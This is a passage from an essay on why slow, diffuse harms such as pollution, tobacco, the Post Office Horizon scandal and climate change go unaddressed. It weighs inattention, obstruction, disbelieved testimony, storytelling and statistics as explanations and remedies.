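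Inattention can't easily explain this delay. The companies advertised because people were already worried, and the US Surgeon General's report on smoking was major news in 1964. Doubt works on people who are paying attention, by giving them a reason to wait for more research. The documents prove that the companies intended to deceive, but not how many years of delay the deception caused. Nicotine's addictiveness, the influence of members of Congress from tobacco-growing states, and the tax governments collected on every packet may also have contributed.

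Well-organised opponents don't always win. *US environmental policy and politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* describes how the agencies of the 1970s matured and expanded even though the environmental movement faced organised opposition in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments also eventually removed lead from petrol, despite resistance from the companies that sold it.

### Telling inattention from obstruction

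Falling public interest can explain weak policy only if public opinion affects policy. Yao, Liu and Stephens (2019) used 41 series of American poll questions to test whether changes in opinion helped to predict later changes in federal environmental spending between 1965 and 2007. They found that opinion had little influence. This is evidence against the simplest version of the inattention explanation, in which spending falls because voters lose interest. The finding is consistent with obstruction, but also with agencies rolling their budgets forward each year. Peters and Hogwood, by contrast, found that government reorganisation usually peaked in the same decade as public concern or the one after, so opinion may affect whether an agency exists more than how much it spends.

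Inattention and obstruction predict different things, and researchers could look for the differences.

| What researchers could compare | If inattention causes the delay | If obstruction causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Periods of high and low public interest in the same harm | Governments act when interest is high | Delay continues even when interest is high |
| Similar harms with and without a profitable industry behind them | Delays are about equally long | The profitable harm lasts longer |
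| Decisions made when unrelated news is heavy or light | Action stalls when other news is heavy | Other news makes little difference |
| The dates of an industry's campaign and of the fall in interest | The dates are unrelated | The campaign comes first |

Comparing busy and quiet news periods would adapt the method that Eisensee and Strömberg used for disaster relief. The method has a weakness here, because lobbyists may also prefer to act when few people are paying attention. If a bill fails during the Olympics, the cause could be distraction or somebody who took advantage of it.

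These cases suggest that either public inattention or business interests can be enough to delay action. Few businesses profit from leaving a county unprepared for a hurricane, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that the United States spent far too little on preparedness. The public was alarmed about tobacco, but the delay continued. Climate change is harder to classify because public interest in it rises and falls, and oil and coal companies have also paid to spread doubt.

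An industry can also cause public attention to fade. If a company pays for reassuring research and people then stop worrying, an opinion poll will show that they have lost interest but not why. Internal documents can show that the company intended this. To find out whether its research campaign worked, researchers would need to test whether interest fell further in places that saw a lot of the campaign than in similar places that saw little.

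## Who suffers slow harms first and whose word is believed

Nixon describes slow violence as happening "out of sight", and Davies asks in reply, "out of sight to whom?" People who live beside a factory often notice a slow harm long before journalists or politicians do, but their warnings may have no effect if the people with the power to act don't believe them.

Davies did fieldwork between 2016 and 2018 in Freetown, a small settlement on the Mississippi River in St. James Parish, Louisiana. Former slaves founded it in 1872 on part of a sugar plantation. About 95% of the people in Freetown and the neighbouring settlements are African American. Freetown lies in an 85-mile industrial corridor that residents and campaigners call Cancer Alley. Davies counts 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries there, while Human Rights Watch (2025) reports about 200 fossil fuel and petrochemical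 operations.

Black families lived in Freetown long before the petrochemical companies came. In the mid-twentieth century, many plantation owners along the river sold their land to these companies. Residents told Davies that the companies later bought out white neighbours and left black families where they were.

### What people in Freetown noticed

A woman whom Davies calls Daisy had lived in Freetown for seven decades, on land her family had owned since 1878. There were 118 storage tanks within two miles of her home. She said the grass no longer grew as green, and that the air was sometimes so full of gas that she could hardly breathe. Other residents described trees that slowly died, vegetables that never sprouted, and frogs and birds that had disappeared. Some showed Davies cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipelines.

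Davies uses the term *slow observation* for the way people who stay in one place for decades can notice changes that a visitor would miss. Davies often could not see these changes himself. This fits the lag rule, since older residents remember the parish before the tanks were there.

The study shows what residents perceived, but it can't establish that the plants caused everything they described, because Davies did not measure pollution or compare Freetown with a similar place without industry. He also met his interviewees through churches, community groups and campaigners, so he probably heard more from people who were already worried.

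### What officials did with the complaints

In Davies's chapter of Müller and Nielsen's *Toxic Timescapes*, the residents said that the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality ignored their complaints about pollution. Sometimes, they said, the person who answered the phone filed a complaint incorrectly. At other times an official came several days later and told them there was no smell, but a visit that late can't show whether there was one on the night of the complaint. Davies gives only the residents' side of these exchanges.

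He also describes a public hearing held before the parish approved Formosa Plastics' plan to build a $9.4 billion plastics complex there. A resident named Loretta, who lived half a mile from the site, had five minutes to speak. She held up a photograph of Keith Hunter, a neighbour who had died after a respiratory illness and had once said he lived next to a "time bomb".

Loretta had a story and an image, which Nixon thinks slow violence lacks. Davies concludes that slow violence persists because such stories "do not count". Nixon partly anticipated this point when he wrote of conflicts over "who bears the social authority of witness", a phrase Cahill and Pain quote. Nixon and Davies mainly disagree about the remedy. Nixon looks to writers who can make the harm vivid, while Davies wants researchers and officials to start from what residents already know.

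But "do not count" could mean two things. The commissioners may not have believed Loretta, or they may have believed her and decided that the 1,200 promised jobs mattered more. If they believed her, more credibility would not have helped. She would have needed more votes, more money or a legal right to stop the project.

### The courts and St. James Parish

Residents have since tried to win such a right. In 2023 three local groups, including Mount Triumph Baptist Church, sued the parish for racial discrimination in its land-use decisions, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Landmark Environmental Racism Case Win* (2025). They want a moratorium on new and expanded petrochemical plants. The plaintiffs say that 20 of the parish's 24 industrial sites were in majority-Black areas in 2023, according to Environmental Health News' *Federal court allows discrimination lawsuit against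 Louisiana petrochemical expansion to proceed*.

A federal district court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in April 2025. In October the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Declines Review, Allowing Environmental Justice Suit Against St. James Parish* (2025). The residents had spent about two years arguing over whether a court should hear them, and these rulings established only that the groups may bring their claim.

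In a separate case, a state appeal court ruled three to two in May 2025 that the parish had broken its own rules by approving the expansion of a methanol plant in a majority-Black district, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *St. James Parish Council broke own rules to okay expansion* (2025). The next month, the court granted a rehearing for a limited purpose (Johnson, *Beverly Alexander versus St. James Parish*, 2025).

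Federal civil rights law has become less useful to the residents. In 2016 a legal clinic at Tulane University argued that another methanol plant would violate Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. The plant still got its permits. Disparate-impact rules allowed federal agencies to challenge a policy that harmed one race more than others without proving that the discrimination was intentional. In September 2026 a federal judge permanently barred two agencies from enforcing some of these rules against Louisiana bodies, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*. Intent is especially hard to prove when the harm comes from dozens of separate permits over several decades.

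The disputes continue. In November 2026, the Sierra Club and RISE St. James, one of the three groups, were suing to overturn the air permit for a Hyundai-POSCO steel mill. They say state regulators skipped an environmental justice review, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Sierra Club, Louisiana group sue to overturn air permit for Hyundai steel* (2026).

### Victims who are not sure

Davies's argument works best where residents know what is happening to them. The sociologist Javier Auyero and the anthropologist Débora Swistun found that residents were less sure in Flammable, a poor neighbourhood beside a petrochemical complex in Buenos Aires. Swistun had grown up there. In one study, half of the children tested there had raised levels of lead in their blood, compared with 17% in a similar neighbourhood elsewhere. Yet residents disagreed about whether the place was contaminated, and the same person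 might sound certain one day and doubtful the next. Auyero and Swistun call this *toxic uncertainty* and argue that doctors, officials, lawyers and company staff helped to produce it by giving residents contradictory messages.

In *(Non-)Knowledge, slow violence and latent conflicts over mine tailings*, Landherr found even less awareness in northern Chile. She carried out 164 interviews between 2014 and 2022, mostly in and around three communities near mine tailings, the finely ground waste left after companies extract the metal. In Pabellón, people had settled beside and partly on top of tailings from a nineteenth-century silver and gold mine. Nobody had fenced off or labelled the waste, and it looked like the surrounding land. Some residents did not know it was there. A campsite had turned the old processing basins into swimming pools.

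A study in 1998 found such high concentrations of toxic substances in Pabellón that it recommended immediate evacuation. A former employee of the German institute involved told Landherr that nobody published the report because the subject was "too hot". Some people in the communities she studied gave samples of blood, hair or fingernails, but the authorities never told them that the samples contained high concentrations of toxic substances. One resident reasoned that if there were any danger, "the state would have done something about it long ago".

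Freetown and Pabellón differ partly in whether the people or the pollution came first. Daisy's family had lived in Freetown for generations when the tanks arrived, so she could compare her surroundings before and after. The people of Pabellón moved in decades after the mine closed, often because they could not afford to live anywhere else, so they had never known the place without the pollution. The pollution was also easier to detect in Freetown, where residents could smell some of it.

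Poverty also makes it harder to investigate a danger. Pabellón had no mains drinking water or sewerage, and one man told Landherr that with all his problems, "the last thing that interests me are those hills". Somebody had to test the soil and tell residents the results, because listening to them would not have been enough to reveal this harm.

### Disbelief and missing words

The philosopher Miranda Fricker names some of these failures in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). *Testimonial injustice* occurs when someone believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about who the speaker is, as when police officers doubt a witness because he is black. Honest mistakes don't count, so an official who doubts a resident because the air monitors show nothing may be wrong but has not committed testimonial injustice.

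Fricker also describes *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society has no shared concept for it. Her example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't name her reason for leaving, and the authorities turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came into use soon afterwards, when women compared their experiences and looked for a name for them.

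Loretta may have faced a similar difficulty. She told the planning commission that further pollution would be "genocide", which she defined as the deliberate killing of a large group of people. Davies defends such language as a way to resist, but the commissioners could easily reject the word because nobody had shown that the companies wanted anyone to die. She needed a word for deaths that officials foresee and permit but don't intend. "Slow violence" may be an attempt at such a word, although it also suggests intent to some listeners.

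The people of Pabellón understood what poison was but did not know they were living on it, so they were missing a fact rather than a concept.

Davies uses a different term, *epistemic violence*, which he takes from the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak. For Davies, it means dismissing what people know because they are not recognised experts. Spivak uses it more broadly in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), arguing that colonial rule imposed a framework in which some people could not make themselves heard whatever they did. One of her examples is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman in an anticolonial group who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody would think she was pregnant, yet people later attributed her death to a love affair.

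Fricker's testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced listener, while Spivak's epistemic violence can occur even when every listener means well. For example, a Louisiana official with no prejudice against black residents may follow a rule that only instrument readings count as evidence. If the state puts few instruments near their homes, the rule still makes their complaints worthless.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

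Britain's Post Office scandal can help test whether slow harms persist because nobody has told the right story or because nobody believes the people telling it. The harm built up over many years in separate places, though it had nothing to do with pollution.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing from branches. The Post Office used its contracts with sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, to make them cover the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Some sub-postmasters went to prison, and others lost their homes or savings.

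The subpostmasters complained from the start. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, reported problems in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, watched her shortfall double while she followed instructions from the helpline. Staff told her and many others that nobody else was having such trouble. Some began to think they must be making mistakes themselves.

| Date | What happened | Who had heard the story | Had a court accepted it? |
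|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Bates and others complain to the Post Office | Post Office staff | No |
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* reports the cases of seven sub-postmasters | Readers of a specialist magazine | No |
| August 2015 | The BBC's *Panorama* broadcasts an investigation | A national television audience | No |
| December 2019 | The High Court rules for 555 claimants that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls | People who follow the news | Yes |
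| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal overturns 39 convictions | People who follow the news | Yes |
| January 2024 | ITV broadcasts the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | Millions of viewers | Yes |

When the drama aired, from 1 to 4 January 2024, the courts had overturned only 93 of the more than 900 convictions, because each person had to appeal separately. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the sub-postmasters, and on 24 May the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act overturned convictions across England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

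### A missing story or disbelieved tellers

Events from 2009 to 2019 support Davies's argument. Journalists had told the story, including on national television, but the Post Office kept denying it and no court had accepted it. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the technical records, so the sub-postmasters had little chance of producing such evidence.

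Events between 2019 and 2024 support Nixon's argument. The High Court believed the sub-postmasters in 2019, and a public inquiry was already hearing evidence when the drama aired in 2024, yet most of the convictions still stood. Within a week of the final episode, the government promised to overturn them all. The drama contained few new facts, but it let viewers follow several likeable people through twenty years of events that they might otherwise have known only as a dispute about software.

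The timing makes it very likely that the drama sped up the law, but it doesn't show that a drama would have worked in 2009. ITV could present the sub-postmasters as innocent because judges had already ruled that Horizon was unreliable. Without those rulings, the Post Office could have dismissed the programme as one side of a dispute, as it did with *Panorama*. Politicians also had another reason to act quickly, because a general election was due within about a year. The sub-postmasters probably needed a court to believe them first, and then a drama to turn that into pressure on politicians.

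Prejudice explains only part of the disbelief. In 2023 a campaigner obtained a Post Office document that told investigators to classify suspects by race, using terms such as "negroid types". But the Post Office also disbelieved white sub-postmasters who had been respected in their villages for years. Many of its staff trusted the computer too much, regardless of who complained.

Some people at the Post Office also had reason to think that the complaints might be true. In July 2013 one of its own lawyers advised that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office continued to defend Horizon for years. When an institution hides evidence that supports a complaint, it is obstructing the complaint, as the tobacco companies' campaign did, rather than misjudging the person who makes it. A better story or a fairer listener might not have stopped this.

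The sub-postmasters also had advantages that people in Freetown lack. They lived all over Britain, their customers knew them, and an expert could find the fault in the software, whereas doctors can rarely trace a tumour to its source.

### When a cluster is only chance

Even after the Post Office case, officials should not always believe people who report a slow harm, because sincere people can be wrong about causes, especially the causes of clusters of illness. Suppose the expected number of cases of a cancer over some period is ten in each of 1,000 towns, and none of the towns has a local cause. By chance alone, about three or four of them will have twenty cases or more. People who live in one of those towns will naturally look for a reason, and may blame a factory if there is one nearby.

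In 2012 the epidemiologist Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 American investigations of suspected cancer clusters, covering 567 cancers of concern. Investigators confirmed an increase in 72 of these and linked three to a suspected exposure. Only one investigation found a clear cause.

This is a poor record for suspected clusters, but it doesn't show that all the others were due to chance. Small towns have too few cases for a reliable test. Suppose pollution raises the expected number of cancer cases in a town by 30%, from ten to thirteen. At the usual 5% significance level, investigators would need to see at least sixteen cases to rule out chance, so they would miss the real increase about three times in four. Finding no significant increase is therefore a weak reason to tell residents that they are safe.

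The evidence from Louisiana is mixed in this way. The state's cancer registry has generally not found unusually high rates across the industrial corridor as a whole. But Kimberly Terrell and Gianna St Julien reported in 2022 that toxic air pollution was linked to higher cancer rates in Louisiana's poorest neighbourhoods and in those with the most black residents. An average for a whole parish can hide such an increase.

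A better approach is to ask what each piece of testimony is evidence for. In general,

odds of harm after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the harm is real ÷ chance of the report if it isn't)

One resident told Davies that "everyone round here knows someone with cancer". About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so people could truthfully say this in almost any town, and the remark barely changes the odds that the chemical plants are causing cancer. The dying fruit trees are somewhat better evidence of pollution, although frost and disease also kill trees. A strong chemical smell at two in the morning is much better evidence, because it would rarely occur without a release of some kind.

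People are more reliable about what they saw, smelled or felt than about what caused an illness. In the Chilean mining town of Tierra Amarilla, residents worried about tunnels under their streets that had repeatedly caused collapses. According to Landherr, a study that the mining company commissioned with state authorities called the danger a myth. A sinkhole 36 metres across later opened in a residential area. By contrast, in dozens of blind trials, people who believe that electromagnetic fields make them ill had real symptoms but generally could not tell whether the field was on or off.

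The number of reports matters too, if they are independent. Suppose a sub-postmaster is twice as likely to report an unexplained shortfall when the software is faulty as when it works. One report then doubles the odds of a fault, and ten independent reports multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten reports that all repeat one person's claim still only double the odds. When staff told sub-postmasters that nobody else had complained, they concealed the best evidence the sub-postmasters had, which was each other's reports.

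A regulator can therefore take lay testimony seriously without accepting every explanation that comes with it. It can record the time and place of each complaint, send someone with a monitor the same night, and publish the whole log so residents can see whether others have reported the same thing. Officials can do this without first deciding whether a plant causes cancer, but if they lose the complaints or arrive three days late, nobody will have the evidence to settle that question later.

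## Stories, images and staged events as ways to make slow harm visible

Officials may believe the people who report a slow harm and still do nothing, because few other voters care about it. The sub-postmasters had already won in court when a television drama brought the public to their side. Campaigners against other slow harms have used books, photographs, stunts and disaster films to supply the characters, pictures and dates that such harms lack. It is fairly easy to show that such a work or stunt drew attention, but much harder to show that it changed policy, because governments often have several reasons to act at once.

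### Silent Spring

Rachel Carson opens *Silent Spring* with a fable about an American town where animals sicken and die and no birds sing in spring. A white powder has fallen on the town, and Carson reveals at the end that "the people had done it themselves". She tells readers that no real town has suffered all these misfortunes, but that each has happened somewhere. The fable combines poisonings that took place years and hundreds of miles apart into a single mystery, set in one town, with the same culprit behind them all.

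In the rest of the book, Carson followed pesticides through water, soil, plants, birds and fish, then turned to the reader's own body, discussing human cells and cancer (Mart, 2010, *Rhetoric and Response*). She also compared the chemicals with radiation, an invisible danger that readers in 1962 already feared.

The *New Yorker* began publishing extracts in June 1962. By mid-August, before the book was in the shops, Carson had received more than 400 letters. On 29 August a reporter asked President Kennedy whether officials would look more closely at pesticides. He replied that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book".

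The chemical industry fought back. Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun a world without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, a spokesman for American Cyanamid, told reporters that misused pesticides had killed 89 people in 1961, while aspirin had killed 128. Counts like these cover people who die soon after a large dose, so they leave out the slow accumulation Carson was writing about. In April 1963, 10 to 15 million people watched a CBS programme featuring Carson and White-Stevens, and Carson came across as much the calmer of the two.

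The book's early effects on policy are well documented. In May 1963 Kennedy's science advisers recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides, and Mart found that almost every newspaper article about their report credited Carson with prompting it. Congress then barred companies from selling pesticides that the Department of Agriculture had refused to register.

It is harder to say how much the book contributed to its best-known result, the American ban on most uses of DDT in 1972. Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* lists other events that kept up the pressure before the ban, including an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, a fire on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River and the first Earth Day. Many readers had also heard about the dangers of pesticides before they read Carson. From 1957 the government had sprayed huge areas against fire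 ants and gypsy moths, and farmers and conservationists had protested as fish and birds died. In 1959 shoppers stopped buying cranberries after a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in the crop. Carson connected such incidents in a single story.

Pesticide use on American farms doubled between 1962 and 1994, and Mart asks why the book did not achieve more. She blames the strength of the farming and chemical industries, and also Carson's caution. Carson feared that critics would dismiss her as a crank, so she kept repeating that she did not want to ban all pesticides. Sympathetic reviewers repeated this, which let people support her without changing modern farming. Mart accepts that a more radical book might have had no influence at all.

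### One character who stands for many

The narrator of *Animal's People*, Indra Sinha's novel about the Bhopal disaster, is Animal, a young man whose spine the poison has bent so badly that he walks on all fours. The effects of the leak are visible in his body whenever he moves, so Sinha doesn't need to keep returning to the night it happened. Nixon calls this kind of book an "environmental picaresque", after the old novels in which a poor rogue tells how he survives.

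Charities also use individuals to represent many victims, and psychologists have tested whether this works. The *identified-victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food.

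In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In the third, which had 159 participants, some letters contained both Rokia's story and the figures.

| What people read | Average gift, first experiment | Average gift, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
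| Statistics, after the lesson | $1.26 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story, after the lesson | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story with the statistics | Not tested | $1.43 |

The lesson made people less generous to Rokia without making them more generous to anyone else. Adding the statistics to her story cut the average gift by 40%. Small and colleagues think people give to Rokia out of sympathy, and that anything that makes them calculate weakens it. This would be a serious problem for campaigners against slow harm, who usually need figures to show that a sick child is not an isolated case.

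But later research casts doubt on the whole effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and classes it as a failure. In that attempt, published in 2023, Maier and colleagues found that the type of victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in giving. It was not an exact repeat, because their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave away real money. In a separate replication of related research, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or a group of eight. Neither the number of children nor their names and photographs made a detectable difference to how much people said they would give.

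Studies outside the laboratory have had similar results. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a review led by René Bekkers in Amsterdam found the effect had also failed in field experiments. In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more money when they were for larger groups of victims. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a larger group may have more friends and relatives to donate.

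One related technique does work, according to the Amsterdam review. Donors give more if they first consider helping one person and then decide how many to help. Considering one person may therefore help people understand a large number, and campaigners have little reason to leave the number out.

These experiments measured small gifts after people had read a few sentences, so they don't test the effect of a novel or a television series. A novelist has several hundred pages to show how a harm develops. *Animal's People* was shortlisted for the Booker Prize in 2007, so it won attention, but it is much harder to identify a decision about Bhopal that the novel changed.

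### Decades side by side

Film-makers have used time-lapse photography to show glaciers retreating. A camera that takes one picture a day for ten years produces about 3,650 frames, which play in two and a half minutes at 24 frames a second, about two million times faster than the events themselves. *Repeat photography* is a simpler method, in which someone photographs a glacier from the same spot many years apart and shows the pictures together. The old photograph lets people compare the present with a much earlier year.

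Inkpen (2024) points out in *Repeat Photography and Global Warming* that the two pictures must also come from the same time of year, because glaciers grow and shrink with the seasons. Even a careful pair shows only that the ice has gone, not why. In the twentieth century, scientists took these photographs to study ice ages and the physics of ice, among other subjects. According to the Environment & Society Portal's summary of Inkpen's book, people have not always seen such pictures as evidence of human-caused warming.

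An old photograph may correct people's beliefs about a landscape without making them feel its loss. High Country News' *On Mount Shasta, a photographic record outlasts living memory* describes one from 1870 that shows the Whitney Glacier, in California, split by giant crevasses. It would show a child born today that the mountain's glaciers were not always so patchy, but it can't make the child miss ice they never saw. Varutti, Gobbi and Gaudio (2025) raise this possibility about historical photographs of glaciers in general in *Shifting Baseline Syndrome (SBS) could limit the emotional connection*. Researchers could test it by showing the same old and recent pictures of the glacier to older and younger people who live nearby.

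Pictures of people might help make slow harm visible, because a viewer who feels little about a shrinking glacier may still care what a family has lost. The journalist John Sutter is making a documentary series, "Baseline", which follows several communities affected by climate change. In *Family photos can fight the climate crisis*, he presents the series as an antidote to generational amnesia.

Repeat photography works only for damage that a camera can record. Photographs of a fish pond at Bien Hoa taken before and after the dioxin arrived could look identical.

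### A cabinet meeting under water

In October 2009 Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, put on diving gear and held a cabinet meeting at a table on the seabed. The Maldives is the lowest-lying country in the world, but the sea around it rises by only a few millimetres a year, so no single day's rise is news. Nasheed staged an event with a date, a named leader and a surprising picture, and news organisations around the world reported it.

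The meeting's effect on policy is doubtful, and accounts differ about what the ministers signed. Waging Nonviolence's *The violence that goes unnoticed* describes a law to make the country carbon neutral within a decade, while news reports at the time described an appeal to other countries to cut their emissions. The Maldives did not become carbon neutral within the decade. Two months after the meeting, the UN climate summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding treaty. But such a small country could hardly have decided the outcome of the summit, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence against staged events in general.

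Few victims of slow harm could copy Nasheed's method, because reporters are less likely to travel to see the residents of Freetown or Pabellón than a president under water. The stunt is also hard to repeat, since a second underwater meeting would no longer be surprising.

### The Day After Tomorrow

Disaster films compress time much further. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, a wave floods Manhattan and an ice age begins within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the release, three weeks after it and four months later. In an essay also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of those who saw the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who did not. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy.

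Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have an effect "at scale". By his figures, about 10% of Americans saw this one. If the film caused the whole difference in concern, its effect on the country was

share who saw it × difference in concern = 10% × 11 points = 1.1 percentage points

The true effect may be smaller, because people who already cared about the climate were probably more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for viewers' politics and backgrounds, but that can't remove every difference between the two groups. His original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), adds that many people in both groups were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it. The surveys also recorded what people said they supported or intended to do, not whether any law changed.

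Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found a more mixed reaction among British filmgoers. Viewers became more concerned about climate change, and many said they were strongly motivated to act, but they also thought extreme events were less likely than before and had trouble telling the science from the fiction. American viewers, by contrast, were more likely than non-viewers to expect intense weather. The two studies asked different questions in different countries, so they may not conflict. Still, the British result suggests that a film can make people care more about a danger while making its most dramatic effects seem less believable.

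### What dramatising costs

*Cinematic Arguments* (2006) describes the paradox of promoting a scientific argument with an openly fictional film. If scientists endorse such a film to explain climate change, sceptics can attack its errors and ignore the evidence. Carson had a milder version of this problem, because critics used her fable to call the whole book unscientific. But some exaggeration can convey a true point, such as that the climate can change abruptly. Leiserowitz says that many Americans in 2004 thought climate change could only be slow and steady, although scientists had found otherwise.

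However, a sudden disaster on screen may lead people to look for the wrong thing. Viewers who expect a wave to destroy Manhattan may pay less attention to a tide that reaches slightly further up the street each decade. The film attracts its audience by leaving out the slowness of the harm, which is what people most need help to notice.

Attention also passes quickly. Visits to climate websites were higher than usual from ten days before the film's release until nineteen days after it, and some organisations missed part of this period because they launched their sites only at the release. The return to normal after a month doesn't prove that people were tired of the subject, because fatigue would mean that each new appeal had less effect than the last, as happened when Americans stopped tweeting about repeated unusual weather. Campaigners who depend on surprise are likely to face fatigue sooner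 than those who publish regular information.

Frightening stories might also persuade people that nothing can be done. The British filmgoers did not react this way at first, but *Does tomorrow ever come?* warns that the public lacked information about what to do. Carson avoided this problem by ending her book with alternatives to chemical pesticides, such as sterilising insects. Her recommendations to Congress were also specific enough for politicians to adopt.

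Finally, a storyteller from outside can draw attention away from the people harmed. Many of Carson's readers remembered the silent birds, and the government eventually restricted the persistent chemicals that killed them. Some of the replacements, such as parathion, break down faster but are far more poisonous to the farmworkers who handle them. Carson had warned about parathion too, but that warning did not fit the story of the silent spring as well.

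*Animal's People* makes this danger part of its plot. Animal tells his story into a tape recorder from a foreign journalist, and he mocks reporters who come to collect other people's suffering. Nixon admits in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* that relations between writers and movements are often "fraught and frictional". He told *Social Text* that Sinha joined a campaign that Bhopal's survivors had already built, while Ken Saro-Wiwa and Wangari Maathai helped to start their own movements. Survivors in an established campaign can more easily correct a writer who gets their story wrong. But people who speak for themselves may run greater risks than a visiting author. Nigeria's military government, for example, executed Saro-Wiwa in 1995.

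## Counts, thresholds and lawsuits as ways to make slow harm visible

A laboratory test can detect dioxin in a fish pond at Bien Hoa that a photograph can't show. Measurements can also show when a slow harm crosses a limit and roughly how many people it kills, and a lawsuit can force a named company to answer for it. But most of these numbers describe whole populations, while a court usually looks for evidence of what happened to one person.

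### Whether the lake froze

Warming can be shown as continuous data, such as a jagged line of average temperatures that climbs slightly over many decades, or as yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, compared the two in experiments with 799 people. Participants judged the impact of climate change to be greater when they saw yes-or-no data, although both kinds reflected equivalent trends. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw yes-or-no data gave a higher rating than about 66% of those who saw continuous data.

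Computer modelling and further experiments with 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of sudden shifts. To see how this could happen, suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below a certain point. Winters start out 1.5 °C below that point on average, vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and warm by 0.04 °C a year.

| Years of warming | Average winter, compared with the point at which the lake freezes | Chance that the lake freezes |
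|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 °C below | 93% |
| 25 | 0.5 °C below | 69% |
| 50 | 0.5 °C above | 31% |
| 75 | 1.5 °C above | 7% |

A lake goes from freezing nearly every winter to hardly ever freezing. The chance that it freezes falls somewhat faster in the middle 25 years, but there is no turning point. Someone who looks at the row of frozen and unfrozen winters may still think they see a turning point.

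Liu and colleagues defend the method as accurate because it doesn't involve showing data selectively. But a campaigner still has to choose which lake to show. If winters at another lake began 5 °C below freezing, it would still freeze about 98% of the time after the same 75 years. Someone who wanted to reassure people could show that lake's equally true record. Campaigners can avoid this problem by showing every lake that has a long record.

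The illusion is harder to defend, because a viewer may wrongly conclude from accurate data that the climate changed suddenly in one particular decade. But a temperature chart can mislead too. Three degrees looks trivial to someone who sees a bigger difference between breakfast and lunch, while the loss of the ice matters to anyone who skates or fishes on it. The freezing record is fair evidence of what warming does to a lake, but poor evidence of how abruptly the climate is changing. Printing the temperatures beside it would help viewers distinguish the effect on the lake from the pace of climate change.

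### Deaths that no certificate records

Official statistics attribute an average of 24 deaths to each of the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the mainland United States between 1930 and 2015, mostly of people who died during the storm, for example by drowning. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) estimate that the average storm leads to between 7,170 and 11,430 *excess deaths*, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the storm. This is 300 to 480 times the official average.

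Storms strike different states at effectively random times, which makes them a natural experiment. Young and Hsiang compared each state's monthly death rate after a storm with the rate they would expect without it, given the state's seasons, temperatures and long-term trends, and national events such as flu outbreaks. Another storm often hits a state before the effects of the last one have worn off, so the researchers used deconvolution to separate the overlapping effects.

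After a storm hit a state, death rates there stayed above normal for 172 months, more than 14 years, and the effect peaked almost six years after the storm. Each storm added an average of 37 deaths per 100,000 people over that period. In a state of five million people, that is about 1,850 deaths, or 11 a month. Roughly 3,500 people would die there each month anyway, so no doctor or coroner could notice the difference.

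Young and Hsiang don't know how the storms cause these deaths. A family might spend its retirement savings on a new roof and later go without medical care, or younger relatives might move away and leave an old person alone. Nearly all the additional infant deaths happened more than 21 months after the storm, so those babies were conceived after it struck.

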